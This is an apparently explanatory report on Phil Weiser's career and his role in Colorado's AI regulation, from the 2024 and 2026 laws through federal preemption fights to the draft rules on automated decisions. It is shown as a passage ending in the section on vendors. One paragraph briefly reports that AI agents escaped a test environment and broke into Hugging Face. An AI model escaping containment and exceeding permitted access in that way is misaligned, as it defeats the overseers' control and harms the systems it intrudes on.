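# Phil Weiser and the Regulation of AI in Colorado

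## Weiser's career and the Colorado laws in brief

Philip J. Weiser is an American lawyer, legal scholar and Democratic politician. He has been attorney general of Colorado since January 2019 and was elected governor in November 2026. Colorado's attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents it in court and enforces the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive trade practices.

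The office matters to AI because Congress has left much of the subject to the states. In a September 2025 speech, published as the Colorado Attorney General's *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), Weiser said the United States had yet to take comprehensive national action on AI. Colorado had already passed a broad AI law in 2024, and it replaced that law in 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the attorney general to write rules that fill in parts of the law, as the office explains on its page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. By writing the rules and choosing the cases, the office will decide much of what the law means in practice. Weiser will hold these powers for less than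 two weeks after the law takes effect, since he becomes governor on January 12, but his office drafted the first rules.

### From antitrust to the attorney general's office

Weiser came to technology through antitrust law. After clerking for a federal appeals judge and for Supreme Court justices Byron White and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, he joined the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1996 as senior counsel to its head, Joel Klein. He worked on telecommunications there, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Our Team*. Congress had just rewritten federal telecommunications law to open local telephone markets to competition.

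He left in 1998 and the next year became a professor of law and telecommunications at the University of Colorado in Boulder, where he wrote and taught on competition and internet policy. After Barack Obama won the presidency, Weiser oversaw the transition team's work on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2009 he took leave from the university to return to the Antitrust Division as a deputy assistant attorney general, one of its senior posts. In 2010 he moved to the White House as senior adviser for technology and innovation to the director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. He then returned to Boulder and was dean of the law school from June 2011 to July 2016.

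Weiser won his first election, for attorney general, in November 2018 with 51.6 percent of the vote, and was reelected in 2022. He continued to work on antitrust in office. Colorado led a group of states in a case against Google over its dominance of internet search. In the September 2025 speech, he attacked the judge's remedy because it still let Google pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default. He argued that those defaults are the most direct way generative AI companies could reach users. His office also joined a federal suit against RealPage, alleging that landlords used the company's rent-setting software to suppress competition.

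In June 2026 Weiser beat US senator Michael Bennet for the Democratic nomination for governor, and on November 3 he defeated the Republican, Victor Marx. *Phil Weiser easily wins Colorado's governor's race against Victor Marx* (Frank, 2026) put Weiser's share of the vote at about 60 percent in early counts. He succeeds Jared Polis, who signed both of the state's AI laws and could not run again because of term limits.

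### Silicon Flatirons

Weiser founded Silicon Flatirons, a center at the law school that studies technology policy, in 1999, the year he arrived in Boulder. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Our Story*, it began as a series of conferences. At the first, "Telecommunications Law for the Twenty-First Century", academics, government officials and industry leaders discussed how policy should respond to the internet. The center says its purpose is to hold discussions among all the groups with a stake in a question, support innovation, and train the next generation of technology lawyers, policy experts and entrepreneurs. Helping start-up companies became a large part of its work from 2006.

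The main meeting is a yearly conference on a set theme, with speakers from universities, government, civil society and business. *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Weiser, 2025), the printed version of Weiser's September 2024 talk at a Silicon Flatirons event, describes a culture in which academics, practitioners and policymakers all get a hearing and students' questions receive particular attention. For 17 years the Colorado Technology Law Journal published much of what speakers presented at the conference. The center says the law professor Tim Wu coined the term "network neutrality" there for the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

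AI has since become more prominent at the conference. The 2024 conference covered, among other topics, how countries and states differ in their approaches to generative AI. Silicon Flatirons' *History of the Annual Flagship Conference* describes the 2025 theme as a "new federalism", in which states make technology policy because Congress has not.

A forum like this cannot bind anyone, but it is useful for bringing out objections before an official has committed to a text. Its weakness is that some groups find it much easier to attend than others. The center's first advisory board drew on technology and telecommunications companies, law firms and universities, and someone whose apartment application was rejected by a computer program is unlikely to be on a panel. Weiser described a similar problem in *Rebuilding Trust Through Regulatory Excellence* (Colorado Attorney General, 2025), a talk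 to Colorado business lawyers in which he criticized the Federal Communications Commission for reviewing mergers in a way that rewards "repeat players" who know how to work the process.

Weiser stopped running the center when he became attorney general, and it now lists him as founder and distinguished adviser. Matt Schmit, a former Minnesota state senator who set up the Illinois Office of Broadband, has been the center's executive director since November 1, 2025, according to the University of Colorado Law School's *Matt Schmit Joins Silicon Flatirons as New Executive Director* (2025).

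### "Entrepreneurial Administration"

Weiser wrote his fullest account of how government should handle new technology before he held elected office. In *Entrepreneurial Administration*, a Boston University Law Review article, Weiser (2017) argued that lawyers have too narrow a picture of what regulatory agencies do. In the usual picture, Congress sets a policy and gives an agency authority over it. The agency either writes rules, after publishing a draft and taking comments, or decides individual cases, and courts review the result.

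Weiser argues that this sequence works badly for fast-changing technology, and drug approval is one of his examples. In the older model, the Food and Drug Administration made a single decision, before a drug went on sale. This was slow and expensive, so patients sometimes waited needlessly for useful drugs. The agency also had no proper process for reviewing a drug after approval, so a harmful one could stay on the market. Having only one chance to review each drug gave the agency a strong reason to take its time, which made the delays worse.

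Weiser's alternative is to experiment before legislating. An agency might convene companies and critics to work out best practices, share regulation with an industry body, or certify firms that meet a standard. A private organization can do some of this too. Lawmakers can then study a working program and decide whether to adopt, change, reject or tolerate it. An agency or private body whose experiment succeeds has, in his phrase, earned its regulatory authority. He conceded that such experiments are not always better than ordinary rules, and he wanted them judged on whether they work, whether they have a proper legal basis and whether the people running them can be held to account.

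Online privacy is the case most relevant to Colorado. In the late 1990s, most websites did not tell visitors what happened to their data. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky urged companies to post privacy policies and warned that legislation would follow if they did nothing. Within two years, according to the article, the share of websites with a policy rose from 14 to 88 percent. Once a company had made a public promise, the FTC could treat breaking it as a deceptive practice under an existing statute. Colorado's AI law likewise makes a violation a deceptive trade practice.

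It is unclear how far the privacy story supports the theory. Weiser himself noted in the article that a posted policy may protect nobody. In the 2024 talk, he recalled that Pitofsky, after several years of this approach, concluded that the country needed a more comprehensive privacy regime. The experiment had produced evidence, but Congress had still not enacted such a regime. The theory also depends heavily on good leaders. Weiser credits Pitofsky at the FTC and Alfred Kahn, who opened the airlines to competition, but judges that the Department of Health and Human Services largely failed with electronic health records. He admits that building up an agency's skills can take longer than its leader's term, and that big new initiatives and headline cases bring quicker rewards.

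### LEED as a model for AI

The article's example of private regulation is LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certificate for environmentally sound buildings. The US Green Building Council, a private organization, developed it although no statute required it to. A building earns points on a 110-point scale, in categories such as energy, water use and indoor air, and the total determines its level of certification. The Council revises the scale after rounds of public comment. A separate institute checks applications and can withdraw a certificate if a builder supplied false information.

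At first the Council had only moral authority. Later, some cities required LEED certification, and several states and the federal government offered incentives for it. Industry groups began to lobby the Council much as they would lobby Congress. Some complained that it shut them out, and Mississippi banned references to the standard. Enforcement appears weak, since a footnote in the article quotes a lawyer who wrote in 2014 that the institute had never revoked a certificate.

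The article also mentions AI, in a footnote on the Partnership on AI, which technology companies set up in 2016 to develop best practices. Eight years after the article appeared, in a September 2025 talk to business lawyers, Weiser named AI as a field for entrepreneurial administration. Later that month he told an AI symposium that LEED was "one promising model to consider". He was attracted to a process open to all sides that could build trust in a product without holding back innovation.

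He gave the idea a single sentence, which doesn't explain why employers would want a certificate. The owner of an efficient building saves on energy bills and can advertise the certificate to tenants. But a fair hiring program benefits job applicants, who neither buy nor choose it. Employers would need some other reason to insist on a certificate, such as better protection if the state investigates them. People would also have to agree on what to measure, and fairness is harder to score than water use.

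### The 2024 and 2026 laws

Colorado did not wait for an experiment. It legislated first, and then changed its mind before the law had applied to anyone.

To see what the main terms mean, suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a Denver hospital uses the scores to decide whom to hire. The program is automated decision-making technology (ADMT) because it processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use in decisions about an individual. The software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the choice of whom to hire is a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as introduced, listed seven areas in which decisions count as consequential: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services.

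The Colorado AI Act (2024 Act), which Polis signed in May 2024, targeted discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care. It also called for risk management programs, yearly impact assessments (written studies of a system's risks) and reports to the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination. Weiser was among those who thought it too burdensome. Lawmakers moved its start date from February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). Weiser's speech to the AI symposium gives the new date as July 1, which is one day too late.

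Polis signed the replacement, the ADMT Act (2026 Act), on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The 2026 Act keeps the focus on important decisions about people, the division of duties between developers and deployers, and enforcement by the attorney general, but drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. The hospital no longer has to study in advance whether the program disadvantages some group of applicants, but it is still subject to existing anti-discrimination law.

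Most of the remaining duties concern information, and they apply only if the program's output "materially influences" the decision. Using software to schedule interviews would not count. The developer must tell the hospital the program's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits. The hospital must notify applicants before it uses the program, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the program played. The applicant can then ask the hospital to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The developer and the hospital must both keep records for at least three years.

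## Weiser's principles for regulating AI and what he asked lawmakers to change

Weiser explained his approach to AI in two speeches, at a Silicon Flatirons event in September 2024 and at an AI symposium a year later. Both times, the 2024 Act had been enacted but was not yet in force, and he wanted the legislature to rewrite it, so the general principles in the speeches are also objections to that Act.

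### Regulating harms

Weiser associates the European Union with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a new technology is a reason to hold it back. He prefers the harm principle, under which regulators ask whether a technology's harms outweigh its benefits. He cited the Obama White House's 2011 guidance on nanotechnology as an example. The White House told agencies to weigh harms against benefits using the best scientific evidence and to leave room for new evidence. Where possible, agencies were to specify the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the method.

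For AI, this means no special rules for uses without a material risk, such as a program that suggests how to decorate a home. If a program recommends a diagnosis, requiring a doctor to make the final decision might be enough.

Weiser also wants the law to target harm rather than the label "AI". His example is Citigroup, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered in 2023 to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian Americans who applied for credit. The bank picked out applicants by surname, using tools that were not AI. A law confined to AI would not have covered the case, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did because it applies to lenders whatever tools they use. In the 2025 speech, Weiser added a hypothetical pair of housing programs. One uses AI to help poor renters fill in applications, and the other screens applicants by fixed rules based on biased historical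 data. A carelessly drafted AI law would burden the helpful program but not the harmful one.

Weiser prefers principles to detailed rules because he worries that detailed rules go out of date. He cites Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a warning. Congress wrote it for young companies that passively hosted other people's words, and giant platforms now invoke it even when their own algorithms promote harmful material. The example supports only part of his argument. Section 230 did fail to adapt, but he also complains that its wording is too broad, and a law made of principles could be too broad as well.

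Weiser would also put duties on developers before deployers, because so much ordinary software now contains AI that broad duties on deployers would reach almost every business and public body. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he proposed exempting companies that have raised no more than $10 million, earn no more than $5 million and are no more than five years old. As a former antitrust official, he was wary of rules that established companies can easily absorb but new rivals cannot. But an exempt company can still sell a hiring program to dozens of hospitals, so the exemption is hard to reconcile with his view that burdens should follow risk.

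Finally, he wants state laws to be compatible, so that a company can comply with one without breaking another.

### The Colorado Privacy Act as a model

Weiser cites the Colorado Privacy Act as proof that these principles work together. The 2021 law gives people broad rights over their personal data and has few provisions about particular technologies. Companies need a person's consent to use sensitive data, such as health, genetic or biometric information. For less sensitive uses, a person can opt out everywhere with one signal, which is simple for consumers and clear for companies. Weiser says his office looks for willful violators and has used the law's cure period, when companies can fix violations, to educate companies as well as to enforce the law.

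Weiser cares as much about how the state made the law as about its content. Consumers, privacy advocates and companies argued over the statute and then over the rules. The 2024 Act, by contrast, passed very late in the legislative session with much less discussion.

The comparison is limited because a shopper can refuse to share data and still buy the shoes, but someone who needs a job can hardly refuse the employer's scoring program. The Privacy Act also weakens one of Weiser's arguments. He told lawmakers in May 2025 that impact assessments could be too costly for deployers, but four months later he said the Privacy Act had shown that risk assessments need not be complex or expensive. If so, the cost of an assessment depends on how the state designs it, and a simpler one for deployers was also an option.

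### From support to a request for delay

Axios' *Colorado attorney general backs AI bill that governor may veto* (2024) appeared on May 16, 2024. Polis signed the bill the next day, while listing concerns that he wanted lawmakers to address before it took effect. On June 13 Polis, Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published an open letter promising to revise the law. They named five areas for change:

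- narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems
- focus on developers and not on the smaller companies that use their products
- replace advance disclosure with investigation by the attorney general after the fact
- make clear that a consumer's right of appeal means taking a complaint to the attorney general
- look for other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation, especially by young companies

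Weiser then became more critical. In September 2024 he still considered it an open question whether advance duties would do consumers more good than harm. By May 2025 Rodriguez had introduced a bill to amend the Act, and Weiser told a Senate committee that it was inadequate. He asked for a one-year delay if lawmakers could not fix the problems before the session ended, and the legislature later approved a five-month delay. He also objected that duties on so many deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

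He had reversed his position on the bill in four weeks, though his views on the substance changed less. In June 2023 he had led 22 other attorneys general in advising the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023), they recommended transparency, testing and assessment, with the closest oversight for decisions that seriously affect people. They also saw potential benefits in impact assessments and outside audits for high-risk AI. Much of the 2024 Act resembled that advice, but the advice was about national policy and did not commit him to a Colorado law that required assessments from every hospital or landlord using a high-risk program. He never asked for outright repeal, and in December 2025 Axios'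 *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that he still preferred to fix the law.

Weiser's view of disclosure changed. The June 2024 letter called for moving away from it. In May 2025 he suggested that deployers might begin by disclosing that they use AI in consequential decisions. That September he wanted laws requiring companies to disclose which decisions AI influences, what data it uses and how people can challenge the result.

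### The five requests and the 2026 Act

The 2026 Act is much closer to Weiser's later position than to the June 2024 letter.

Lawmakers partly met the request for a narrower definition. The "materially influences" test excludes many minor uses, but the new Act dropped the term "high-risk AI" and defines ADMT by what the technology does. On its face, that definition includes a simple scoring formula that uses no AI. It is broader than the letter proposed but fits the argument Weiser drew from Citigroup.

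Lawmakers also only partly shifted the focus to developers. Deployers no longer have to write impact assessments, the duty Weiser objected to most, but they still carry most of the remaining duties. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the Act does expressly allow AI companies to be held liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. Weiser had also wanted developers to test their systems. The duty to describe a program's known limits is weaker because it doesn't require developers to look for them.

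Weiser's request to replace advance disclosure with later investigation failed, but by then he had come to support disclosure himself. The law no longer requires reports to the attorney general about discrimination, but disclosure is now its core.

Lawmakers also did not adopt Weiser's version of the right of appeal. A rejected job applicant can ask the employer, not only the state, to review the decision. This is probably better for the applicant, because someone at the employer can change it within days, while an attorney general's investigation is slow and may never begin.

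The last request, for a more welcoming climate, was an aim not tied to any specific provision. The 2026 Act should cost companies less than the 2024 Act would have, but no one can measure its effect on investment before it applies.

### Why others wanted stronger duties on deployers

Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, wanted a way to double-check that an automated hiring or firing decision had not been biased. In KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), she said a system could go wrong because the developer trained it badly or because the deployer used it in a way the developer never intended. Duties on developers alone do little about misuse by deployers. Kjersten Forseth, a consultant who represented consumer and worker groups in the negotiations, complained that developers were also resisting accountability. If developers and deployers can blame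 each other, the person who lost the job or the loan has nobody to hold responsible.

Two of Weiser's examples support the case for duties on deployers. In one, Citigroup, the lender, made the decisions. In the other, from the 2024 speech, Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning program to look for childcare benefit fraud and penalized families based on its risk scores alone. They wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and more than a thousand children ended up in foster care. Weiser told the story to show why governments need safeguards. It also shows the weakness of relying on investigation after the fact, since a later penalty cannot undo the time a child spent in foster care.

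A rejected applicant also sees only one decision, while the employer can compare hundreds and notice that the program keeps rejecting older people. A developer may not see those results, especially if it makes foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build on. Weiser nevertheless named the makers of these models as a main target for regulation.

Weiser replied that many deployers are unprepared for such work and that his office could not police them all. That is convincing for a small shop with a scheduling tool, but less so for a bank or a hospital chain, which already employs people to check its compliance with other laws. Lawmakers could have kept a simple assessment for large deployers and exempted the rest, much as Weiser proposed to exempt young developers.

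### Federal attempts to override state law

While Colorado argued over its law, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 a House committee amended the budget bill to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws about AI and automated decisions. Weiser co-led a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposing the ban, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025). He objected that ten years was far too long and that companies might claim the wording exempted any use of AI, even from general laws. He conceded that the ban, read charitably, would push states to legislate against harms such as unfair denial of credit instead of against AI, an approach he recommends. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys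 General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported.

On November 25, 36 attorneys general signed a letter opposing a new federal moratorium on state AI laws. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* does not list Colorado among the signers, but Weiser wrote to congressional leaders separately the same day. Congress left the ban out of its annual defense bill, but on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's law. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the administration said it would restrict federal money to states that did not comply. Weiser said Colorado would challenge the order in court, KUNC reported. A week later he joined 22 other attorneys general in opposing a separate effort by the Federal Communications Commission to override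 state AI laws, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*.

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the 2024 Act. The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. Its order gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the attorney general adopts final rules, including rules under a replacement law. The 2026 Act may therefore face the same challenge, although it drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

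The FTC (2026) took a different approach in July, when it proposed a policy statement that names Colorado's AI law. The FTC argues that AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate output a system can give, and that a state law against unequal outcomes may push a company to alter that output. In the FTC's view, a company that does this without telling customers deceives them and breaks the federal law against deceptive practices. The FTC concludes that the state law conflicts with federal law, so federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so. Lawyers call this implied preemption.

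Weiser and 20 other attorneys general responded in a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They argued that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted, and that the FTC had admitted its statute does not expressly preempt state law. They also rejected the idea that states distort an otherwise neutral output, because companies already shape their systems through the data they choose and the behavior they reward in training. They added that customers expect a hiring tool to be lawful.

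The legal part of this reply is stronger than the technical part. The attorneys general wrote that adjustments to prevent discrimination do not reduce accuracy. That is true when an adjustment corrects for skewed data, but forcing equal results between groups can make some predictions worse. Testing is needed to tell whether a particular adjustment does so, and neither side offered a general answer.

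### Patchwork or preemption

Weiser has repeatedly warned that differing state laws create a costly "patchwork", and he has cited Colorado's own law as an example. He has also opposed nearly every federal attempt to eliminate it. In the May 2025 testimony, he called state action a "second best strategy". He would prefer a national law, but Congress has failed to pass one, so states must either act or leave the problems unaddressed.

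Weiser explained his position most fully in his November 2025 letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*. He wrote that federal law could appropriately preempt state regulation if Congress passed a strong and protective framework and state attorneys general could enforce it. He had taken the same position on data privacy in 2019. He opposed banning state regulation without federal rules to replace it. To show the danger of such a ban, he pointed mostly to chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves and barely mentioned hiring or credit. He also repeated his criticism of Colorado's law, but said that bad state laws should be improved.

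Weiser can oppose both a patchwork of state laws and a ban on them without contradicting himself, because a patchwork makes companies pay more to comply, while a ban without federal rules leaves people unprotected. But he did not define a strong framework, so he could find almost any bill too weak. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, comes closer to testing his position than the earlier bans did. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but also require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Those terms address two of his complaints about the 2025 ban, its length and its lack of federal rules.

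Weiser took a harder line in September 2026. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General, lists Colorado among the signers of a letter to Congress from 26 attorneys general. They wrote after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The signers asked for federal safety testing and a government-led response to such incidents. They also said that any federal law must leave state laws in force, which is hard to reconcile with Weiser's earlier offer to accept preemption. The joint letter is weaker evidence of his own view than a letter he wrote alone, because it is a compromise among its signers, but it is ten months more recent.

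## The attorney general's power to write rules

The 2026 Act leaves some of its most important terms to the attorney general's office, which must write rules on two subjects and may write rules on the rest.

### Required and optional rules

The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, lists the relevant sections of Colorado's statutes in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Section 6-1-1704(4) requires rules on what a deployer must tell someone after an adverse outcome, such as a rejected job application. Section 6-1-1705(3) requires rules on that person's rights to see the data used, correct it and ask for human review. Section 6-1-1706(5) permits any other rules needed to implement or clarify the Act, including rules on when an output "materially influences" a decision.

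In the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly said it wanted rules on disclosure because the right content and format may differ between sectors. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027, for those rules. But the optional power may matter more, because if a hospital's use of a scoring program falls outside the "materially influences" test, the hospital owes a rejected applicant no explanation, regardless of the disclosure rules.

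Section 6-1-1707 of the 2024 Act allowed Weiser to write rules but did not require him to, and in September 2025 he postponed rulemaking. He probably waited because he was asking lawmakers to rewrite the Act, which could have made any new rules useless within months. Impact assessments, for example, would have needed detailed rules, but the legislature later dropped the assessments. The delay left companies with a start date but no guidance. The 2026 Act set a deadline for the rules it required, so Weiser could not postpone those.

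The office still cites section 6-1-1707 as one source of its authority, which is odd because the 2026 Act repealed and reenacted that whole part of the statutes. But the office also relies on the new sections and on its general power to make rules under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

### The 2026 drafts

The office took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). It began the formal rulemaking process on August 11 by filing a draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). People who commented by September 4 could influence the revised draft that the office promised by September 23.

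The revision, known as the interim draft, is dated October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing on October 26. Written comments were due the day of the hearing. Anyone could testify, in Denver or by video.

There is no public sign that the office had adopted final rules by early December, so the interim draft is the latest known text. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) describes many of the draft's provisions and objects to several. Crenshaw wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation.

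### When a score "materially influences" a decision

Under the Act's definition, the output must be more than a "de minimis" factor (one too small to matter) and must affect the outcome. This is difficult to apply when a person sees a score and then makes up their own mind. In August the attorney general's office published two possible standards for such cases and asked the public which to adopt.

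Suppose a recruiter at the Denver hospital opens an application and sees that the program gave it a low score. She then reads the full application, decides the candidate has too little experience, and rejects him.

Both standards presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it is about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and it is consistent with the outcome. Here the score is about the candidate, the recruiter saw it, and a low score is consistent with a rejection. The Act's duties therefore apply unless the hospital can rebut the presumption with evidence.

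Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. A factor is not de minimis just because others mattered more. The hospital could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter recorded her own judgment before she could see the score, never looked at it, or decided against it, but none of this happened. It could also show that she applied a documented cut-off that the hospital applies to everyone, such as a minimum of three years' experience. Without a cut-off, the hospital needs other persuasive evidence that her judgment was independent of the score, which is hard to produce once she has seen the score.

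Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, and it may qualify if independent information played a significantly larger role. The hospital would probably succeed under this standard. It can point to evidence that the recruiter reviewed substantial information besides the score by reading the whole application, that the applicant's limited experience was consistent with the rejection, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself because choosing candidates is her job.

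Standard 2 exempts more decisions partly because it allows the score to have some real effect, as long as other information mattered much more. The evidence it requires also shows whether the recruiter did a proper review, not whether the score swayed her. A low score may lead her to read a thin résumé more harshly, but the hospital's evidence would look the same whether or not it did.

If the hospital concludes that the score was de minimis, the candidate gets no explanation and has no right under the Act to a review. The hospital makes this judgment first, and a candidate who never hears about the score is unlikely to challenge it.

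Standard 2 gives employers a reason to have qualified people read applications. Standard 1 also gives them a reason to use human judgment, but most clearly when the recruiter records that judgment before seeing the score. Recording it first is a better safeguard, though it would force many employers to change how they work. Neither standard helps an employer that lets software make the selection. If a program picks ten of 87 applicants for interviews, as in one of the August draft's examples, and nobody reads the other 77 applications, the presumption still applies under both standards.

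Business groups preferred Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the office to adopt it in a strengthened form.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that happened to match a human's independent conclusion. The interim draft adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw. The draft also accepts consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision as grounds for rebuttal.

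The Chamber still wants the office to remove the condition that an output be "consistent with the outcome", because a match does not prove influence. That is true, but the condition only creates a presumption, and the employer, unlike the applicant, has records that could rebut it. The Chamber also asked the office to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people. That would exempt the rule-based housing screen that Weiser cited in arguing against laws aimed only at AI.

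Consumer groups had the opposite concern. In July the Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking the office to use the rules to close loopholes in the Act. The presumption closes one, since an employer cannot avoid the Act just by saying that a person made the final decision. But at the October hearing, EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. The choice of Standard 2 supports that complaint. Comments closed on the day of the hearing, so any change in response would have to come in the final rules.

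Standard 2 also brings Colorado closer to California, whose rules take effect on January 1. California covers a system only if a business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. The recruiter would probably meet that test. Colorado's law is still broader, because it covers tools that merely assist a decision and has no exemption for small organizations.

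### What a rejected applicant can find out

The Act requires a deployer to explain the program's role in a decision in plain language, and the August draft would also require the deployer to give the principal reasons for the decision. An employer could name a credit score and length of employment as reasons, but citing only its internal standards would not be enough. A landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, 82 out of 100 in the draft's example, and the rental history and credit score behind it.

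A deployer that cannot accurately explain the reasons for a consequential decision would violate the Act. In practice, this would stop a company from using a program to help make such decisions if nobody can explain the program. The draft protects trade secrets, but a deployer that withholds information must tell the person affected that it is doing so.

At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The August draft had tried to limit duplication by letting a lender that already sends a notice under federal credit law use that notice if it added the information Colorado requires about the program and the applicant's rights.

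The sharpest dispute over disclosure is about whether deployers must name the sources of their data. The August draft requires them to name each source on request, including data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies. The interim draft kept this requirement and, according to Crenshaw, assumes that deployers know their vendors' sources. The Chamber argued that large companies may be unable to trace every source and should disclose only categories, such as "public records". But an applicant who finds a false criminal record needs to know which database supplied it, or they may lose the next job because of the same mistake. As a fallback, the Chamber proposed naming only the direct supplier, so the applicant would at least know where to ask next.

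The applicant can also request the data itself, including the final score. The Chamber said disclosing scores could help people work out how a proprietary model operates, and asked the office to limit disclosure to the categories of data behind them. The interim draft still requires disclosure of the score. One person's score reveals little about a model, although someone who submitted many test applications could learn more.

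The right to correct data is narrower. The interim draft confirms that it does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, a limit the Chamber welcomed. An applicant who thinks a score is unfair must therefore find a factual error in the data behind it. The August draft makes this easier when the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, because the applicant's word is then enough to establish that the data is wrong.

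The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF 2026), a data policy think tank, had asked the office to reduce conflicts with the Colorado Privacy Act and to align that law's definition of automated decision-making with the one in the 2026 Act. The August draft uses the Privacy Act's provisions on correction, appeals and data security, but it refers to the 2026 Act's definition without aligning the two.

### Human review

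Under the Act, a human reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the program's output. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence and not simply default to the output.

The August draft adds that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. ADMT may not assist in the review. The reviewer has 45 days to finish and must give reasons specific to the evidence.

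The reviewer's task depends on what may have gone wrong. In one example, a program advises a landlord not to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, but the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared her. The reviewer must consider that proof, because the program lacks it and running it again would not help. In another example, a store's program refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer can stop after finding that the program worked correctly and the shopper's credit score was too low. The second example fits poorly with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence, since a program can work as intended and still rely on a false record.

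Under the August draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on the harm, the cost, the company's size and several other factors, and the deployer must prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. Its examples treat housing as such a need but do not settle whether a job is one, so a hospital with thousands of applicants could argue that it cannot afford to review every rejection.

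A review may also come too late to help a job applicant. The hospital has 30 days to explain the rejection and another 45 to complete a review once the applicant asks for one, by which time it may have hired someone else. The August draft tells deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which gives an employer with an urgent vacancy considerable discretion over whether to wait.

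Crenshaw objected that the interim draft's rule on human review is still too prescriptive because the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary omits the Act's requirements that the reviewer consider evidence and not default to the output. The Chamber has a stronger case against requiring an independent reviewer, which the Act's definition does not mention. Protection from retaliation is easier to defend, because reviewers have little real authority to override a decision if they could lose their job for doing so.

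### Outside vendors

The Act does not say who is responsible when a deployer relies on a program that another company runs. Suppose a staffing agency ranks candidates with its own software and a hospital hires from the top of the list. The hospital makes the decision, but the agency has the data and may be the only one in contact with the applicants.

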